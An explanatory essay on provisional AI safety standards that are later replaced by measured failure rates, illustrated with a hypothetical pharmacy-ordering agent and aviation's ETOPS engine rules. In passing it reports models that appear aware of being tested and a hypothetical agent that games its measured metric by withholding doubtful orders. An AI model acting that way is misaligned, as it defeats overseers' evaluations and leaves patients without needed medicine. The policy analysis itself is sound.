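# Provisional AI safety standards and their replacement by post-deployment data

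## What is a provisional safety standard, and why write one?

A provisional safety standard is a safety rule that an authority adopts but says it intends to revise or replace when specified evidence arrives. For artificial intelligence, the authority starts with a standard in words, such as Britain's benchmark of a careful and competent human driver for self-driving cars. Once systems in use have produced enough data, it replaces the words with a numerical limit on how often a defined harm may occur.

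The reason to start with a provisional standard is that evidence from use arrives only after a system is deployed. Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, to handle pharmacy orders. The agent reads prescriptions, checks them against patients' records and sends the dispensary a list of what to pack. Before any pharmacy uses it, a regulator can look at test results, but there is no record of use. Two years later there may be an excellent record, but by then half the country's pharmacies may depend on the agent.

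*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. The dilemma is sharp for AI because the best systems improve from month to month while major legislation takes years, and because at least 700 million people were already using leading systems every week when the review appeared. Fixing a fault after deployment also disrupts work that has come to rely on the system. The report makes no policy recommendations, but one possible response to the dilemma is to set a provisional standard and later replace it using post-deployment data.

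### Why testing before deployment is not enough

The regulator needs a second stage because tests cannot establish how safe the pharmacy agent is. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for this. Many benchmarks (standardised tests of AI systems) fail to measure the ability they claim to measure, for instance because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Good scores are also a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. In one study they cite, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of the more reliable versions.

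Customers will also use the agent in ways that nobody foresaw. A pharmacy that bought it to fill repeat prescriptions may start asking it which drug to substitute during a shortage, and no tester will have tried that. Even small differences in input can change a model's behavior. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent after minor changes to a prompt's form.

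Models also increasingly show signs of knowing that they are being tested, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this as one reason why an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A simpler problem is that developers often choose test cases because they are hard. OpenAI built some of its safety tests around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns readers not to treat the error rates as estimates for ordinary use. A regulator cannot use such tests to estimate how many pharmacy orders in a million will go wrong.

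### The two stages, step by step

In the pharmacy case, the regulator starts with a *qualitative standard*, a safety rule expressed in words that call for judgement. The rule is that the agent must handle orders at least as safely as a careful and competent pharmacist. The human pharmacist is the *comparator*, whose existing performance is the benchmark for the new system. To enter the market, the company submits a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is acceptably safe for a stated use. That use might be repeat prescriptions only, with a pharmacist checking every bag before it leaves the counter.

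Permission to sell comes with a duty to report. When the agent orders a wrong dose, the pharmacy sends the authority an *incident report*, a record of a harm or near-harm involving the system. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor commissioned, that a particular advantage of such reporting is that regulators can learn of harms they did not think to list in advance. They also warn that people underreport even when the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

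Even with full compliance, incident reports would cover only the occasions when something went wrong. The regulator therefore also needs *post-deployment monitoring*, the systematic collection of data on how the agent behaves in real use, including the orders that go through without trouble. Companies may not volunteer this data. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of openness in which 14 major AI developers averaged 15% for sharing information about the effects of their models in use.

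With both kinds of data the regulator can calculate a rate. The denominator is *exposure*, the amount of use over which the regulator counts incidents, and here the natural unit is the order:

rate of harm = number of harmful incidents ÷ exposure

Suppose the agent specifies a wrong dose 600 times in 3 million orders. Pharmacists catch 588, and the other 12 reach patients. If the harm of concern is a wrong dose that reaches a patient, the rate is 12 ÷ 3,000,000, or 4 per million orders. The same 12 incidents in 300,000 orders would be 40 per million, so a count of incidents without the number of orders is of little use for comparing the agent with anything.

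The errors that pharmacists catch are also worth counting. A wrong dose on the order list is a *precursor event*, a more frequent and less harmful event that can lead to the harm of concern. At the rates above, the first 100,000 orders would contain about 20 wrong doses on the list, but on average only 0.4 would reach a patient, so the regulator could measure precursors much earlier. The regulator can use precursors to estimate how many wrong doses reach patients only while pharmacists keep catching the same share of errors. That share may fall, because people tend to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias.

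The regulator can now set a *risk threshold*, a numerical limit on the rate of a defined harm. The data inform the choice of limit, but someone still has to decide how much harm to accept. If pharmacies without the agent let 6 wrong doses per million orders reach patients, the limit might be 6, or 3 if the legislature wants the new technology to be an improvement.

A *replacement rule* is the legal provision that fixes when, on what data and by whose decision a numerical limit replaces the wording of the provisional standard. For example, it might require the medicines authority to publish a limit within six months of the ten-millionth monitored order, after an outside audit of the counts. Without such a rule, the provisional standard could stay in force indefinitely.

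Even a well-drafted switch can go wrong. Suppose the law lets the authority lower the limit of 6 but never raise it, and a later audit finds that the true human figure was 9. The authority could not raise the limit in response. A mechanism that lets a standard move in only one direction is called a *ratchet*. Or suppose the company holds the order logs, employs most of the people who understand them, and gradually persuades the authority to adopt its view of which errors count as harm. This is *capture*, in which a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of those it regulates.

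In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a related sequence for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. They think the regime should probably rely more on specific rules over time. These rules would mostly prescribe conduct, such as a set testing protocol, whereas the two-stage design ends in a limit on measured harm. Both approaches start with general wording because nobody yet knows which precise requirement would keep the risk acceptable.

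Their argument rests on disputable assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules from the start might be preferable if such assumptions are wrong.

### Provisional standards and provisional permissions

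A provisional standard differs from a *provisional permission*, which lets a company sell or operate one product while its evidence is completed, under a legal standard that does not change. The regulator could have handled the pharmacy agent this way. The law might permanently require that a dispensing system's benefits outweigh its risks, and the regulator might let this one agent onto the market for two years while the company finishes a large trial. If the trial goes badly, the agent comes off the market and the law stays as it was. Under a provisional standard, the rule itself changes in response to the evidence, for this agent and every later one of its kind.

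There are precedents for both provisional standards and provisional permissions. The rules on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest suitable airport changed as regulators gained data on engine failures. Early approval of a medicine leaves the legal test for medicines unchanged and gives one manufacturer time to finish its trials. The distinction matters because different people have to act. A provisional permission depends on the company to complete its study, and on the regulator to withdraw a product that patients and doctors may already be using. A provisional standard depends on the authority, which may never replace it or may use bad data when it does. A legislature can combine the two by licensing the pharmacy agent for two years under a standard that is itself due for replacement.

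### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is to wait for data, which lets the regulator avoid writing a useless rule that later proves hard to remove. But if pharmacies may use the agent in the meantime, patients bear the risk, and nobody has to keep the records the regulator needs. If the regulator instead bans the agent until the data arrive, patients are safe from its errors but lose any benefit, and only small trials can produce data on its use.

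In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to waiting in the first sense. They argue that setting the bar for evidence too high leads regulators to neglect some risks systematically, and that calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. They think AI regulation should aim first to produce evidence, which supports the reporting duty more directly than it supports any particular standard in words. Even a cheap and effective measure can take years to become mandatory. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in all new cars until 1968, as Bommasani and colleagues recount.

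A regulator could instead set a numerical standard now. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and that a statistical test then check the system before deployment. The test makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system becomes in its most likely wrong answer. It estimates the probability of a failure from the spread of those scores, and repeats this for a sample of inputs. The estimates came within 1% of the true figure on networks small enough for an exact calculation.

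This gives developers a clear pass or fail, and it separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the engineering question of whether a system meets the limit. Its weakness is that test conditions differ from real use. The method leaves out deliberate attacks, and it relies on a statistical assumption about the scores that Levy and Perl acknowledge does not hold in every domain. Random changes to sampled inputs are also a poor substitute for the questions pharmacy staff will ask. The test also cannot determine what the limit should be. The regulator could base it on the record of human pharmacists, which is a reasonable start, but that record does not include errors that only a machine would make.

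*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives numbers differently, for cyberattacks and biological misuse. Its method splits each danger into scenarios, separates the harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds, and estimates the added harm using indicators such as benchmark scores. It also accounts for deployment conditions. Regulators could revise the resulting estimate of expected harm as better data arrive, so this number is provisional too. It gives companies and auditors a common measure from the first day, but it rests on a model's assumptions until experience can correct them. Those assumptions are hard to check at present. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus in the field, and note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones.

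Keeping the qualitative standard permanently has some advantages. It can cover a new kind of failure without an amendment, and companies find it harder to satisfy by ticking boxes. According to Schuett and colleagues, it also gives developers less certainty and makes enforcement more expensive. Vague wording can leave almost nothing to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, gave one policy 10% on a criterion for deployment safeguards because the policy promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate". A public regulator could word its standard more carefully, but it would still have to argue each case afresh, even after millions of monitored orders had made it possible to calculate a failure rate.

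The remaining option is to rely on liability: people use the agent, and courts award compensation when it injures someone. No official has to predict anything, and a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. AI companies are already subject to tort, contract and criminal law, and Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect liability to play a key role in protecting victims. They also explain why its reach is uncertain. An injured patient may be unable to trace a wrong dose to a particular design choice, especially when the company's risk records are private, and responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the firm that built the pharmacy application, the pharmacy, or all of them. Compensation also comes after the injury, and a judgment about one patient gives other pharmacies little idea of how often the agent errs. But a legislature can keep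 liability alongside a provisional standard, and the records the standard requires would make a patient's claim easier to prove.

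## What should the first standard say?

A regulator must be able to apply the first standard to a system with no record of use, and data collected later must be able to show whether the system met it. Legislators and companies have so far tried "acceptable" risk, risk tiers, reasonable care and capability thresholds. A regulator or company can apply each of these now, but none would let anyone calculate a failure rate later.

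### What the current wordings require

Article 9 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification and AI in some regulated products. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a provider must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. That sentence doesn't specify who judges, but in practice the provider does so first. An independent assessor then checks the work for some regulated products, and market authorities can challenge the result after sale.

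Article 9 requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. But the provider chooses them, and the article does not tie them to the level of risk that counts as acceptable. If Article 9 covered the pharmacy agent, one company could allow one wrong dose per 1,000 test orders and a competitor one per 10,000, and each could argue that its threshold was appropriate.

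Technical standards may provide more precise wording. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 2026 and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, keeps Article 9's wording but requires the European Commission to request such standards without undue delay. It also postpones the Article 9 duty to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

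Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out how a signatory decides whether a large-scale danger is acceptable. The company defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It adds a safety margin, for instance to allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out, and may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It then sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

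The company writes the criteria and applies them, and the AI Office reviews its reasoning. The requirement that tiers be "measurable" is less demanding than it looks, because the tiers can be based on capability alone. A company can measure how many virology questions a model answers correctly without learning how many attacks the model will make possible. The code also lets companies estimate probability and severity in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

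*Reasonable care* is a standard of conduct from ordinary negligence law. A company must show that it took the precautions a sensible company would have taken in its position, and a court usually decides after someone has been harmed. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have applied this duty to "algorithmic discrimination", which roughly means AI systems unlawfully disadvantaging protected groups. The law also called for risk-management programs and impact assessments, and the state's attorney general would have enforced it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). CFO Dive reports that the AI company xAI sued, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. Colorado repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect. *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), from the law firm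 Ropes & Gray, lists the duty of care among the obligations dropped in the replacement law.

New York's law on the most advanced AI models originally banned a large developer from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". An amendment signed in March 2026 removed both the ban and a required yearly independent audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original law set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Mondaq lists California's as 50 deaths or the same sum. These thresholds specify how severe an event must be, but not how likely it is allowed to be. Both states now require large developers to publish their own approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains.

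The companies' own safety policies have therefore become part of the law's content. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It recommends that any developer whose models reach this threshold make "a strong argument" that users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. For now the company mostly judges itself, with some outside review, but it thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

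Numerical thresholds still require judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and someone must judge whether automation caused the doubling or whether extra staff or computing power did. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that a new model had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

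A threshold stated in words can still lead to a decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI could not rule out this level of hacking ability in an upcoming model. The company relied on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments. It acted because it could not rule the danger out, so it did not need proof. It is harder to know when safeguards are good enough. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company's standard for protection against misuse, to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, leaves the required level of assurance very unclear.

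### How far company policies are from numbers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the research organisation SaferAI graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each policy on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, with 50% for a structured approach that had important gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

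The companies did worse on setting numbers. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds of danger, the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One of the few real examples was OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which is reached when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% for quantitative targets for its safeguards against misuse. The study's example of such a target is that fewer than 1% of *jailbreaks*, attempts to get round a model's restrictions, succeed.

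No company defined the risk it would accept by both severity and probability. In its policy, xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, while OpenAI specified thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A complete limit would add a probability, such as a less than 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the company's models contribute to an event of that size.

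These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly, and one with a precise but recklessly high threshold could score well. The study also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Reluctance probably does not fully explain the low scores. A company that copied the best provision from every policy would reach 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that the industry still lacks methods for setting numbers. A regulator therefore has no good industry figure to copy into a first standard.

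### Applying words through a safety case

When the standard is in words, someone has to connect the words to test results. A safety case does this by breaking one broad claim into smaller claims, each with evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. Suppose the pharmacy company claims that its agent, with a pharmacist checking every bag, handles repeat prescriptions at least as safely as a careful and competent pharmacist. Part of its case might look like this:

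| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely lists a wrong dose | It listed 4 wrong doses when testers replayed 20,000 old prescriptions | New prescriptions will resemble the old ones |
| Pharmacists catch nearly all its errors | They caught 196 of 200 errors that testers planted | Real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones |
| Pharmacies will use it only for repeat prescriptions | The software blocked all 1,000 other orders that testers tried | Staff cannot bypass the block |

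The first two rows give an estimate of the risk to patients. The agent errs once in 5,000 orders and pharmacists miss one in 50 of those errors, so we would expect about one order in 250,000, or 4 per million, to result in a patient getting the wrong dose. To complete the case, the company would have to show that careful pharmacists do no better on the same kind of prescription.

A regulator should examine the right-hand column most closely. Pharmacists who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than they will on a busy day a year later. Both error rates also rest on only four events, so the true risk could easily be several times higher or lower. The safety case shows which steps these doubts affect, although it cannot remove them, so the regulator can reject a specific step without having to argue about safety in general.

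Safety cases for the most advanced models use less familiar arguments. According to the SaferAI study, a developer typically argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful act. The written justification under the EU code is much like a safety case. It lists the conditions under which its argument would fail, which is especially useful for a provisional standard because a regulator can monitor those conditions after release. For the pharmacy agent, one condition might be that pharmacists catch fewer than 95% of planted errors in a repeat of the trial.

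### Wording that later data can test

Two inspectors with the same order logs should be able to calculate the same failure rate and agree on whether it meets the standard. The standard must therefore name the harm, the population at risk, the unit of exposure, and either a numerical limit or a comparator.

Suppose again that 12 wrong doses reach patients in 3 million orders, a rate of 4 per million. If 60,000 of those orders were for children and children received 6 of the wrong doses, the rate for children is 100 per million, compared with about 2 per million for everyone else. A standard would hide this difference unless it protected adults and children separately. Article 9 requires providers to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups, but it does not require a separate rate for them.

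A badly chosen unit of exposure can be manipulated. If the company splits every order into two, the same 12 wrong doses fall across 6 million orders and the rate drops to 2 per million, although no patient is safer. The standard must define an order, perhaps as all the medicines one patient receives in a month.

The comparator can also mislead if it covers different work from the agent's. Suppose the agent handles only repeat prescriptions, which are easier, and lets 4 wrong doses per million orders reach patients. Pharmacies without the agent might let through 6 per million overall, but only 3 per million among repeat prescriptions. The agent would have a lower error rate than pharmacists overall, but a higher one than pharmacists doing the same work.

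The wordings now in use do badly on this test. Article 9 names broad kinds of harm but no comparator or unit. Reasonable care has a comparator, the sensible company, but it compares conduct rather than outcomes, and a careless company can avoid harm for a year by luck. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons compares a team using the model with one that has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, but nobody can collect incident data from a world where teams have only those models.

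A regulator could rewrite "the overall residual risk is judged to be acceptable" for the pharmacy agent as follows:

> When the agent handles repeat prescriptions, wrong doses shall reach patients no more often per million orders than in pharmacies that handle similar repeat prescriptions without it. This limit shall apply separately to adults and children.

The sentence contains no numerical risk limit, so the regulator can adopt it before anyone knows the human error rate. At launch, the company meets the standard by presenting a safety case. Later, the regulator compares the records of both groups of pharmacies, and can eventually replace the comparison with a numerical limit. The comparison requires counting the pharmacists' errors as carefully as the agent's, which few pharmacies may welcome.

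The larger drawback is that the new wording covers only a single harm in a single use, while the original covered every risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent could leak patients' records or repeatedly delay orders for people with unusual names and still comply. The company could even improve its score by holding back every doubtful order, which would reduce wrong doses but leave some patients without insulin.

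The regulator could add late orders as another measured harm, but each added harm needs its own definition and count, and the list can't include failures that no one has foreseen. It is better to keep a general duty alongside the measurable one to cover harms that aren't measured.

### When rules are worth their cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes legal rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, whereas a court or official decides the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving dangerously is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create because someone must work out the right answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to use because people must guess what the law requires and an adjudicator must work it out for each case.

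It follows that rules suit frequent conduct, since lawmakers pay to create a rule once but everyone pays to interpret a standard again and again. If both would lead to equally good conduct, a rule is cheaper overall when:

number of cases > (extra cost of creating the rule) ÷ (saving per case from having it)

Suppose a numerical limit for the pharmacy agent would cost $2 million to develop and a qualitative standard $200,000. If each case costs $1,000 to resolve under the limit and $10,000 under the standard, the limit breaks even after 1,800,000 ÷ 9,000 = 200 cases. Novelty raises that number, because when the necessary knowledge does not exist, the authority must either pay for large trials or guess, and if it guesses wrong, it must pay to write the limit again.

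This supports starting with words, although the usual advice that standards suit rare and novel conduct only partly applies. The agent's conduct is novel but not rare, since it may fill millions of orders in its first year. But the cost of applying the law depends on how often somebody has to make a legal judgement, and one licensing decision can cover all those orders. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, so the AI Office could examine each argument individually for years. A regulator facing hundreds of pharmacy products, each with frequent updates, would reach the break-even point much sooner.

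The volume of use also increases the harm a company can do by misjudging a standard. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. A company that misjudges what counts as "acceptable" may repeat its mistake in every pharmacy until an official intervenes, endangering many more people than a driver who misjudges what counts as dangerous. This is a serious objection to a standard whose meaning is settled only after harm occurs. Requiring approval of a safety case before sale partly answers it, because the company learns in advance how the regulator interprets the words in its case.

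Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when its content is settled, so a standard can be detailed. The authority can therefore specify the harm, the population, the unit of exposure and the comparator on the first day, when this takes little effort, and set the permitted rate once it has the data to choose one.

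## How did aviation replace rules with measured failure rates?

Twin-engine airliners once had to stay within an hour's flying time of an airport, but they can now cross almost any ocean if engines of their type rarely shut down in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made this change in stages between 1977 and 2007 through its ETOPS programme (originally short for "extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes"). ETOPS is a close, though unplanned, precedent for replacing a provisional standard with a measured limit.

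### From 60 minutes to 180

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the distance rule to 1936, when operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes from an adequate airport, at the aircraft's cruising speed on one engine. If one engine fails, a shorter flight to an airport gives the other less time to fail too. The limit was the same however reliable a particular engine was.

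The rule let the FAA authorise exceptions. It first did so for ETOPS in 1977, for Caribbean routes up to 75 minutes from an airport (FAA, 2007). In June 1985, when airlines wanted to fly twin-engine jets from the United States to Europe, it published a circular explaining how to get approval for 120 minutes. A second circular raised the maximum to 180 minutes in December 1988. In 2007 the FAA wrote the scheme into binding regulations and allowed routes beyond 180 minutes.

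For the first few years there was no numerical limit on engine failures. Between 1985 and 1989, the FAA approved aircraft using a "fix all problems" approach, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003). FAA engineers identified what had gone wrong with the engines in service and required fixes as a condition of approval. They added conditions when new problems appeared, and airlines began to object to compulsory upgrades in which they had no say.

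To protect passengers from unreliable engines, the 1988 circular added a limit on how often engines could shut down, which the FAA could use to judge whether a fleet was reliable enough. In April 1990, FAA managers agreed to stop adding requirements unless a fleet exceeded the limit or some other unsafe condition arose, so the limit also protected airlines from open-ended demands.

This short period most resembles the two-stage design, because the FAA relied on engineering judgement while it gained experience and then adopted a numerical standard. But the 60-minute rule included no procedure for replacing it, and 24 years passed between its adoption and the Caribbean exceptions. The 60-minute rule is still the default for any airline without ETOPS approval.

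### How the limits work

| Maximum time from an airport | Year introduced | Limit on shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1953 | None |
| 75 minutes (Caribbean) | 1977 | None |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | None at first; 0.05 from 1988 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| 207 minutes (North Pacific, when nearer airports are unavailable) | 2000 | 0.02 |
| Beyond 180 minutes generally | 2007 | 0.01 |

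A twin-engine aircraft accumulates two engine-hours for every hour it runs both engines. The FAA calculates the rate over the previous 12 months:

shutdown rate = in-flight shutdowns in 12 months ÷ thousands of engine-hours in the same 12 months

Each month, the new figures replace those from the same month a year earlier. The count covers the "world fleet", meaning every aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine, including those that never fly far from an airport. An engine could therefore build up the record it needed for approval on mid-ocean routes by flying over land, where a shutdown usually meant an unplanned landing nearby.

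The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* normally requires a world fleet to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours before approval based on service experience. Fifty twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about eight months to reach that total. At the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, we would expect only five shutdowns, few enough that chance could noticeably affect the measured rate. The FAA may accept fewer hours if there are compensating factors, such as experience with the engine on another aircraft. A type with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get approval for 120 minutes only if the manufacturer lists fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

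The airline needs its own approval. Under the 1988 circular, it normally had to operate the aircraft for 12 months before flying 120-minute routes, then fly those routes for another 12 months before moving to 180-minute ones.

Even an engine shutdown needs a careful definition. United and Continental Airlines worried that the FAA's draft would count events in which the crew never shut the engine down. The final version excludes an engine that goes out and relights automatically, as well as one that keeps running but fails to give the desired thrust. It includes an engine that a pilot briefly switches off and on again, even if it then runs normally for the rest of the flight. Boeing wanted to divide the number of shutdowns by hours in flight, but the FAA kept engine-hours because the industry already tracked them.

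### What happens when a fleet exceeds its limit

Exceeding a limit leads to an investigation, not an automatic ban. If the world fleet's rate is too high, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. It can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that may require repairs or withdraw the type's ETOPS approval. The FAA maintains that it can treat a high rate as an unsafe condition even if no single cause of the shutdowns would qualify as one.

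Individual airlines have slightly higher trigger rates. An airline that exceeds its trigger rate must look for a common cause or a systemic fault in its operations and report what it finds. The FAA promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. If it finds that such a fault caused a series of shutdowns, it may revoke the approval or shorten the permitted distance until the airline corrects the fault.

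The FAA shows this restraint because automatic revocation would have punished small airlines for bad luck. A hundred twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten such aircraft accumulate only 73,000, so a single shutdown raises the airline's rate to 0.014. Because the rate is a 12-month average, it then stays above 0.01 for a year.

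### Why engine shutdowns were worth counting

An engine shutdown is a precursor to the accident the FAA feared, the loss of both engines far from an airport, which is too rare to measure directly. Suppose each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours and a ten-hour flight is always three hours from an airport. The chance that either engine stops during the flight is about 1 in 2,500, and the chance that the other stops during the diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 42 million, or less than once a century at 1,000 flights a day.

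The FAA linked shutdowns to accidents with a simpler comparison, which it presented to the committee drafting the 2007 regulations:

exposure index = L × D × E²

Here L is the length of the route in nautical miles, D is the average distance to a diversion airport, and E is the shutdown rate. A longer route gives the first engine more time to fail, and a longer diversion gives the second more time. E is squared because both engines must fail. For a 5,500-mile route with an average diversion of 800 miles and a rate of 0.02, the index is 5,500 × 800 × 0.02² = 1,760. If the rate halves to 0.01, the average diversion can grow to 3,200 miles without changing the index.

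The index shows which combinations of route and reliability carry the same risk as flights the FAA already allowed, whose record it considered excellent. It doesn't give the probability of a crash, so the FAA could avoid estimating a very small probability. But the new limit was acceptable only if the old level of risk was.

European authorities preferred a limit that tightened as diversions got longer, from 0.014 for three hours to 0.01 for ten. The FAA chose a single limit of 0.01. It thought this was strict enough that other equipment, such as the cargo fire suppression system, would determine how far an aircraft could safely go.

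The same method allowed much higher shutdown rates for aircraft with more than two engines. A three-engine aircraft could have a rate of about 0.2, and a four-engine aircraft 0.1, and still match the risk of a twin at 0.01. Engines were already far more reliable than that. The FAA left these rates out of its design requirements because it feared encouraging a lower standard, and used them only as triggers in airlines' monitoring programmes. A limit calculated from acceptable risk can be looser than current practice, and publishing it may encourage companies to lower their standards.

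The squared term is also valid only if the engines fail independently. The FAA warned that the biggest threat came from a single cause stopping several engines. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 nearly lost all three engines because a part had been installed improperly on each, and volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. Two twin-engine airliners ran out of fuel and landed without power, in Canada in 1983 and the Azores in 2001. A low shutdown rate offers little protection against such events, so the FAA also kept rules about conduct, including rules that barred one person from servicing both engines at the same time and required conservative fuel loading.

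The estimate for the pharmacy agent has the same weakness, because it multiplied the agent's error rate by the share of errors that pharmacists miss. If the agent's most plausible errors are also the hardest for pharmacists to spot, more wrong doses will reach patients than estimated. Many pharmacies using the same model could also have the same fault on the same day.

Investigating each shutdown made up for some of the limits of counting them. Airlines must investigate every shutdown. Manufacturers must investigate those attributable to their designs and normally report the world fleet's figures to the FAA every month, according to the regulation reproduced by ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations. Five shutdowns are too few to establish a rate very precisely, but each may reveal a fault that engineers can remove from every aircraft of the type.

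### What happened to engine reliability

Worldwide, ETOPS flights by twin-engine airliners rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA once considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and aggressive maintenance, which manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets below the ETOPS limits.

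The improvement is real, but it is hard to say how much of it ETOPS caused. There was no comparison group, and the FAA was assessing its own programme. Engines on three- and four-engine aircraft also improved. The FAA thinks they benefited from work done for ETOPS, but general progress in engine design would have produced the same pattern. Still, the failure rate fell while use expanded greatly. It also helped that airlines had a reason to produce the evidence, since they wanted the longer routes that looser limits allowed and could get them only with reliable engines.

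### The aircraft that did not wait for data

The Boeing 777 won ETOPS approval without the service experience that earlier aircraft had needed. The FAA introduced a method for it called "early ETOPS", which relies on evidence about design and testing. The manufacturer must show that the new aircraft doesn't have the faults that caused shutdowns and diversions on its previous aircraft. It must also find and fix problems during development through a formal reporting system, which continues after the aircraft enters service.

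The current version of the method requires the manufacturer to test the engine with its complete housing, then take it apart to look for wear. Test crews fly the longest permitted diversions with an engine shut down, and with the worst equipment failures that might occur in service. If the aircraft depends on its auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that can supply electricity, one unit must run through the equivalent of 3,000 flights. Where the manufacturer relies on analysis to show that the engines are reliable, it must aim for the same shutdown rates of 0.02 or 0.01. Under a middle route, the manufacturer can skip part of the flight-test programme if the fleet has at least 15,000 engine-hours.

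After approval, once the world fleet reaches 250,000 engine-hours, the manufacturer must work to keep the fleet's measured failure rate within the ordinary limits. The FAA granted approval based on a detailed safety argument and required the service data afterward instead of beforehand.

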